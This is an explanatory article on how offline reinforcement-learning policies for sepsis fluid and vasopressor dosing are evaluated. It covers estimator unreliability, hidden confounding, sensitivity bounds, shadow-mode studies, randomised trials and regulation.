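The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues thought that rewarding only survival kept the program from learning how blood pressure responds to treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials of different pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival. Their argument seems stronger. They also agreed that the AI Clinician might have learned some wrong decisions and was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

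### What 17,550 evaluations found

Jeter and colleagues re-examined one system, but reported gains can also depend on design choices that most studies do not vary. Lu and colleagues' sensitivity study, described earlier, showed that the recommended doses change with the network design, the window length and whether the state includes past doses. They compared recommendations, not survival, so their results do not show whether the estimated gains change too.

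Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the estimates by scoring ten policies with nine measures on 13 groups of MIMIC-III patients, under three reward designs and with five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The policies were four reinforcement learning methods, a network trained to predict the doctors' doses, and five naive baselines, including random doses, no drugs and maximum doses. They reasoned that an estimator is probably unreliable if it scores a naive baseline above the clinicians.

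One of their rewards uses NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs. The policy loses up to one point in each time window, depending on the score, and one more if the patient dies, so values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' recorded decisions averaged −4.39.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| "Weight" baseline | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
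| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Prediction of doctors' doses | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |

With WIS, random doses beat the clinicians and most of the learned policies. The "weight" baseline scored highest, but its doses almost never matched the clinicians', so its estimate probably rests on few patients. With the doubly robust estimator, all ten policies beat the clinicians, and giving everyone the maximum doses came second. If those estimates were right, even the worst of the ten policies would cut the clinicians' total penalty by almost two-thirds.

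The reward probably explains part of the WIS result. It penalises every window, so short stays incur less total penalty, and importance weighting gives short stays more weight. Under a reward based only on survival, the learned policies generally did beat the naive baselines. The best method also changed with the reward. The deep Q-network most often did best with NEWS2, conservative Q-learning with survival alone, and the network that predicted doctors' doses with SOFA and lactate.

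Luo and colleagues also report a result that favours reinforcement learning. Among patients whose NEWS2 risk fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 with WIS, against −3.01 for the network that predicted doctors' doses and −3.41 for the clinicians. They see this as a sign that some patients would benefit. But they defined the group by how patients' risk changed during the stay, which a doctor cannot know in advance and which treatment affects. It was also one of 12 subgroups, so some large differences would arise by chance.

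Their test of calibration complicates the earlier advice to model the clinicians carefully. They adjusted the behaviour policy's probabilities with temperature scaling, which makes a network's predictions more or less confident overall. This moved more of the probabilities close to 0 or 1 and made the largest importance ratios larger, and some naive baselines still scored higher than the clinicians. The model was least accurate on the smallest probabilities, which produce the largest ratios.

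The study did not test its estimates against returns held out from the records, so it cannot show which are closest to the truth. It does show that a paper using one estimator and one reward could have reached a different conclusion with another equally common choice.

### A language-model policy in 2026

The language-model policy that Pei and colleagues evaluated in November 2026 went through more checks than the two early systems. The table lists the checks that each paper's main text reports.

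| Check | Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | Komorowski and colleagues, 2018 | Pei and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients | 3,580 | 79,073 | 500 |
| Other hospitals | none | many, in eRI | one, vasopressors only |
| Score for random doses or no treatment | neither | both | random doses |
| More than one estimator | no | no | yes |
| Effective sample size | not given | not given | 1.9 |
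| More than one reward | no | no | no |
| Estimator tested on returns set aside | no | no | no |

The doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.881, against 0.667 for the clinicians, on a scale where survival earns 1 and death −1. Stays averaged just under ten decisions, so a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the final reward to about 92% of its original size. The gain of 0.214 therefore corresponds to about 12 fewer deaths per 100 patients, of whom only 15 died. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) gave a gain of 0.118, or about 6 fewer deaths. The first gain is nearly twice the second, and either would be extraordinary for a change in fluid and vasopressor doses.

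The effective sample size of 1.9 is the main reason for doubt. A single patient carried about two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues limited each decision's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. They point out that an earlier study had a similar problem, with an effective sample size of 3.33 among 2,531 admissions.

A control in the same paper shows that the doubly robust estimates can be far wrong. Pei and colleagues trained a small network only to copy the doctors' doses, so its value should have been close to the clinicians' 0.667. Instead, the estimate was −0.481, which would mean that about three-quarters of patients die. The 95% interval ran from −0.819 to 0.896, almost the whole possible range. The estimate's error is about five times the gain reported for the language-model policy.

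For a policy based on the AI Clinician's approach, with a neural network in place of the clusters, the doubly robust estimate was −0.517, far below the clinicians' value, while the FQE estimate was 0.646, above the clinicians' 0.567. With an effective sample size of 1.0, the doubly robust estimate depends on one patient, and the FQE estimate depends on how well a fitted model extrapolates. Data from the 500 test patients can't show which estimate is right.

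Pei and colleagues disclose nearly all of this. They describe their values as estimates under a particular protocol, not as changes in mortality, and say that any clinical use would first need prospective evaluation. Their intervals also leave out the uncertainty from refitting the models.

### Do the gains appear in other hospitals?

The AI Clinician's test on eRI is the largest attempt to show that a learned policy works outside the hospital its training data came from. Jeter and colleagues doubted the eRI cohort because the study excluded so many hospitals and patients, and because the AI Clinician paper mentioned differences in how the sepsis criteria were applied. Komorowski and colleagues answered that they had used the same definition in both databases and had excluded hospitals that did not reliably record infusion rates. They put the rate of sepsis at about 10%. Jeter and colleagues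 had calculated 83.5% from the flow chart, which left out patients without a suspected infection.

Testing the policy on other hospitals guards against one that won by luck among 500 candidates, but not against errors common to both databases. In both, the sickest patients probably receive different treatment for reasons the record captures incompletely, a problem that *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes as central. Komorowski and colleagues also used the same estimator on both sets of patients. In eRI, they used deaths in hospital as the outcome because the database lacks deaths within 90 days, which the policy had learned to prevent.

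Pei and colleagues tested a harder kind of transfer by applying the language model trained on Boston patients, unchanged, to 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital, 34% of whom died. They refitted the value model and the model of clinicians' behavior locally and evaluated only the vasopressor dose. To keep the weights stable, they blended every policy with the local clinicians' dosing pattern.

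The estimated gain fell from 0.214 to 0.058, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This is hard to interpret because the blending pulls every policy towards the clinicians. Random vasopressor doses, blended in the same way, scored 0.330, the same as the clinicians, so the evaluation would probably also miss a real improvement.

The small network that copied doctors' doses gives a cleaner comparison. Choosing the best of eight doses it proposed raised its FQE value by 0.128 in Boston but lowered it by 0.024 in Beijing.

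## What else is needed before a policy is used on patients?

Researchers can compare a policy's estimated value with held-out returns, a second estimator's result or data from patients at another hospital. None of these comparisons can reveal information that doctors acted on but never recorded.

### The patient who looks overloaded

Charts don't record the fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that a program may therefore recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much. The clinician then gives less, and often nobody charts the reason.

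In an invented example, 900 patients have the same recorded state, with an arterial pressure of 62 and a lactate of 3. Of these, 300 have swollen legs and wet lungs, which the doctors notice but do not chart. The doctors give most of these 300 patients 250 mL of fluid and most of the other 600 a litre.

| Patients | Fluid given | Number | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 250 mL | 200 | 120 (60%) |
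| Overloaded | 1 litre | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Not overloaded | 250 mL | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Not overloaded | 1 litre | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| **All, as the chart shows them** | 250 mL | 400 | 300 (75%) |
| **All, as the chart shows them** | 1 litre | 500 | 400 (80%) |

The larger dose helps nobody and kills 20 of every 100 overloaded patients. But a program has only the last two rows, so it learns to give everyone a litre and estimates 80% survival. If doctors followed this policy, 120 overloaded patients and 540 others would live, which is 73% of all patients. If they gave everyone 250 mL, 80% would survive, though the estimate from the records is 75%.

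The estimates would still pass the usual checks. Weighting 80% and 75% by how often doctors gave each dose puts survival under the doctors' own policy at 77.8%, which matches the logged survival of 700 out of 900. A random half of the patients would show the same pattern, so the split-sample check would also succeed. The effective sample size for the one-litre policy is 500, which would pass too. Data from another hospital whose doctors have the same habit would give the same wrong answer, and more patients would only make the evaluator more confident in it.

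### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

A researcher cannot tell from the records whether such a factor exists, but can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes this strength with a number, Γ. For two patients with identical records, Γ is the largest ratio the researcher allows between the odds that doctors give each of them a litre. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds are 1 to 2 for an overloaded patient and 2 to 1 for anyone else, so Γ is 4.

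*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) instead compares each patient's odds with the average odds for everyone in the same recorded state. The average here is 5 to 4, which gives the same habits a Γ of 2.5. Any reported Γ therefore needs to come with its definition.

Under Kallus and Zhou's definition, if doctors give a dose to a share p of the patients in a state, the correct weight for a patient who got it can lie anywhere between

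1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ × (1/p − 1).

For the litre, p is 5/9, so with a Γ of 2.5 the weights can range from 1.32 to 3. Survival is lowest when the patients who died get the largest weight. The 100 deaths then count as 300 patients. Since the weights must add up to 900, the survivors count as 600, and survival is 67%. Survival is highest when the patients who died get the smallest weight. The table shows this calculation for both doses.

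| Γ | Survival if everyone gets 1 litre | Survival if everyone gets 250 mL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 78% to 82% | 72% to 78% |
| 2.5 | 67% to 85% | 54% to 83% |

With a Γ of 2.5, the ranges contain the true values of 73% and 80%, but they overlap too much to show which dose is better. They already touch at a Γ of 1.25, where doctors who give a litre to 56% of patients overall would give it to 50% of one hidden group and 61% of another. So a very slight difference in how doctors treat the two groups could account for the larger dose's whole five-point advantage.

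The value of Γ has to come from outside the data. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who make the decisions, or reporting the Γ at which the conclusion fails and letting readers judge whether it is plausible. For fluid, an intensive-care doctor would probably put the ratio between a patient who looks dry and one who looks swollen well above 1.25.

A hidden factor that influences every decision is much worse. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect and an unrecorded trait that alone determines who does well. Suppose half the patients have the trait and doctors treat them 59% of the time, against 41% for the others, which is a Γ of 2. After 13 decisions, a patient who got the treatment every time is about 91 times as likely to have the trait as not. Weighted importance sampling would give a success rate of 99% for always treating and 1%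 for never treating, when the true rate is 50% for both. In a real stay, later measurements would partly reveal the trait, so the bias should be smaller, but it would still grow with the length of the stay.

Namkoong and colleagues assume that the hidden factor affects only one decision, at a known time, and that the team then follows protocols based on recorded measurements. Their example is the decision to give antibiotics on arrival, which undiagnosed heart failure can affect by delaying the diagnosis of sepsis. They used Oberst and Sontag's simulator to compare a policy that starts with antibiotics with one that initially withholds them, using records confounded with a Γ of 5. Their bounds showed the antibiotic policy to be better up to a Γ of 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies bad returns by Γ and divides good ones by it, showed this only up to 1.75.

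The simulated stays had at most five decisions. Namkoong and colleagues say that beyond ten decisions there is too little overlap between the policy and the recorded care, and sepsis stays average about 13. The assumption that only one decision is confounded fits antibiotics on arrival much better than fluid, because a doctor giving fluid can look at the patient's legs every few hours. Allowing even two to five confounded decisions would require a different method.

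Kallus and Zhou allow the unmeasured factor to act at every step, but past treatment must not change it. It could be a patient's income or attitude to risk, but not fluid overload, because earlier fluid causes it. They tested their bounds on a random walk and a grid of nine squares. They recommend using such analyses to guide further investigation or a randomised trial, not to replace a trial.

### When doctors stop treatment

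A lower vasopressor dose usually means that a patient is improving, but it can also mean that the patient has been moved to comfort care. When a patient isn't going to recover, doctors may agree with the family to stop life support, including the vasopressor. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites evidence that the share of intensive-care deaths that follow such a withdrawal ranges from 0% to 84%. The paper's own data had no label for these withdrawals.

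A program that copies average doses can learn to give less vasopressor as lactate rises, even when doctors give more to the patients they are still treating. Suppose that at a lactate of 5, doctors give 95 of 100 patients a dose of 0.40 and have stopped treating the other 5, so the average is 0.38. At a lactate of 10, they give 60 of 100 patients 0.50 and have stopped treating the other 40, so the average falls to 0.30.

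Ren and Liao looked for this pattern in two policies trained on MIMIC-III. One was a Medical Decision Transformer, a network similar to those in language models. It predicts the doctors' next dose from up to six four-hour windows of measurements and past doses. The other, HCT-RL, was their own design. It does not use past doses as input, and it learns partly from rewards.

The Decision Transformer did better than HCT-RL on the standard measures. Its mean squared error in predicting the doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742, and its value estimated by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) was 65.3, against 63.4. A policy that stops treatment when doctors stopped it scores well on prediction error, and FQE learns from the same records.

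One audit changes only one part of a patient's record and measures how the recommended dose changes. The expected change comes from treatment guidelines, so the audit does not require an estimate of survival.

| Change to the record | Expected response | Decision Transformer | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in creatinine, a kidney measure | almost none | average change of 0.060 | average change of 0.032 |
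| Lactate set to 15 levels from low to very high | more treatment | fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | rose steadily, by about 10% |
| Pressure lowered, alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | steeper rise in vasopressor when all three worsen | about the same rise | steeper rise |

When Ren and Liao applied the policies to MIMIC-IV without retraining, the Decision Transformer recommended less vasopressor when all three signs worsened than when only the pressure fell.

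This is good evidence that prediction error and FQE can miss a dangerous response. The evidence for the cause is weaker. Ren and Liao describe the lactate result as a reduction in vasopressor, but that test measured fluid and vasopressor together, so either could have fallen. They had no comfort-care labels, so they inferred the explanation from the pattern. They also calculated the percentage changes from the response at the lowest lactate they set, two standard deviations below the mean, which is probably below zero because lactate is so skewed.

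HCT-RL's success may come from two design choices that push it towards more treatment, which the audit rewards, rather than from better causal reasoning. It leaves past doses out of the state, and Lu and colleagues found that this raises recommended doses. Its training also counts errors 21 times as heavily in windows where the doctors gave treatment. Ren and Liao themselves call the audit a necessary safety screen that cannot certify better outcomes.

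### Reviewing the advice

"Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare" (Gottesman et al., 2019), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, suggests asking whether the program had all the variables that influenced the doctors, how many patients effectively support the estimate, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future patients. Researchers can answer the second question by calculating an effective sample size from the records, but the other two need clinicians and new patients.

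The easiest step is to show clinicians individual recommendations. They would immediately reject a policy that withholds treatment from patients in deep shock. But if a patient's swollen legs aren't recorded in the chart, a reviewer working from it would miss them, as the policy does, and would probably accept a recommendation to give a litre of fluid.

Researchers can also list dangerous situations in advance and count how often the policy's advice leads to one. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, using four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation. One such hazard might be advice to stop the vasopressor while the arterial pressure is 50. This test does not use importance weights, so a small effective sample size does not affect it, but it covers only the hazards on the list.

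Doctors may also ignore advice or follow only part of it, so the effect on patients depends on how they respond. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on this question with 24 patient scenarios, chosen to include some where the AI Clinician's doses were close to those doctors had given and others where one or both differed. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians who discussed a sepsis case were sceptical of AI advice on the first fluids, which follow a protocol, and more open to it on later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. Five people are too few to generalise from, but their preference makes sense because doctors have the least guidance on the later decisions. However, learned policies are also hardest to check on those decisions.

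### Running the policy beside the doctors

In silent running, or shadow mode, the software calculates recommendations for current patients, but the treating team does not act on them. Researchers can then check what an old database cannot show, such as whether laboratory results reach the software in time and whether the policy's advice still makes sense for today's patients.

According to the registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, an earlier study, XP1, tested the system in shadow mode by showing off-duty intensive-care doctors batches of de-identified patient data. The aims of XP1 were to connect the software to live records and check its safety in current British patients. The doctors could not examine the patients, so they had no information beyond what was in the chart.

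XP2 would put the software on dedicated bedside computers in four London intensive-care units, with a planned 64 participants, including both patients and senior doctors. Doctors could compare its advice with the patient's condition. If the software recommended a litre of fluid and the doctor refused because the patient had fluid in the lungs, somebody could record that reason, adding a previously hidden factor to the data. The study also excludes patients who are not receiving full active care, which removes most of the comfort-care problem. Its stated purpose is to test whether bedside use is feasible before a large randomised trial.

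XP2 does not seem to have started, although its planned completion date was June 2023. One registry site still lists it as not yet enrolling, and another lists its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. A separate observational study, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, is listed as enrolling. *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives the study's planned size as 15 participants.

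There appears to be no published prospective test in which a learned policy influenced the fluid or vasopressor doses of patients with sepsis. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) reviewed reinforcement learning and other methods for tailoring fluid treatment to individual patients. They described most of the data as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

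### A large study that is still retrospective

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), examined when to add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine, a narrower question than the AI Clinician's. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on three other datasets with 10,217 patients from 227 American hospitals. The only choice each hour was whether to start vasopressin.

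The rule would have started the drug in 87% of the external patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared hours when the doctors' action matched the rule with hours when it did not, adjusting for recorded confounders. The odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high when the action matched (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

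A yes-or-no choice avoids most of the trouble with rare dose combinations, but the analysis can adjust only for what the records contain. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that the source of infection and the time taken to control it are missing. The variables they describe also don't include decisions to limit treatment. If doctors have agreed not to add another drug for a dying patient and the rule recommends it, the death is counted among patients whose treatment departed from the rule, which makes the rule look protective.

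The study's reported E-value was 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor linked to both departures from the rule and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could explain the whole association. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the weaker end of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.91, so a factor of that strength would be enough to make the result compatible with no benefit. A decision to limit treatment is almost certainly a stronger factor than that.

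The result also depended on the settings.

| Change to the analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pittsburgh data | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | not statistically significant |

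They also checked an outcome that vasopressin should not affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. They interpreted this as no association, but the interval is too wide to exclude a bias as large as the effect they report.

Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit than OVISS did. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, cites pooled trials of vasopressin-type drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). It describes the OVISS benefit as larger than expected and advises caution, but adds that the right timing might matter. The November 2026 trial of earlier vasopressin found no improvement in mortality, which also makes a large benefit less likely. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomised trials.

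### What a randomised trial would add

In the example of the overloaded patients, a trial would assign the litre or the 250 mL at random. Overloaded patients would be about equally common in both groups, whether or not anybody charted the swelling. Survival would be about 73% with the litre and 80% with the 250 mL. Roughly 630 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

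Trials are already testing simpler strategies. The protocol for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial, or VASSPR (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), describes a comparison in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches every month between starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and starting it at 0.4. The OVISS rule's median of 0.20 lies between the two. VASSPR therefore tests whether starting earlier is better on average, but it doesn't test whether a learned rule can pick the right time for each patient.

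Its design would still suit a learned policy. Randomising whole hospitals by month makes doctors less likely to apply what they learn from the advice to patients in the comparison group. Doctors can depart from the assigned strategy, and the analysis keeps every patient in their assigned group. The result therefore measures the effect of a hospital adopting the strategy, including cases where doctors overrule it. An independent board reviews safety every six months.

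Peltan and colleagues expected to enroll about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. Detecting half that difference, 2.7 percentage points, takes about four times as many patients, or roughly 8,000. Raghu and colleagues estimated a gain of that size for their best policy in 2017. A trial of a learned dosing policy would therefore have to be very large unless the policy's true benefit is much greater than the trials of fluids and vasopressors suggest.

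A machine-learned tool for sepsis has reached a randomised trial. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes the trial, PRECISE, in which an algorithm groups patients by their vital signs. When a patient belongs to a group that seemed to benefit from balanced salt solutions in earlier data, the trial randomly assigns either usual care or an alert that prompts the doctor to switch from normal saline. PRECISE tests only this change of fluid type, not doses or a sequence of decisions, but it shows that researchers can build the advice, randomisation and data collection into a hospital's record system.

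### What the law asks for

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they do not have to rely primarily on the software. A policy built on 750 clusters might come close to meeting this condition by showing how many similar patients got each dose and how they fared, but a policy that acts on 64 unnamed numbers from a recurrent network probably could not.

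The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in its highest risk class if those decisions could cause death, as the choice of vasopressor dose can. Manufacturers of devices in that class generally have to carry out clinical investigations.

Neither law requires the investigation to be randomised. Without randomisation, a manufacturer might compare patients whose doctors accepted the advice with patients whose doctors refused it. Doctors would refuse the litre of fluid mostly for patients who looked overloaded. More of those patients would die, so the advice would appear to save lives.
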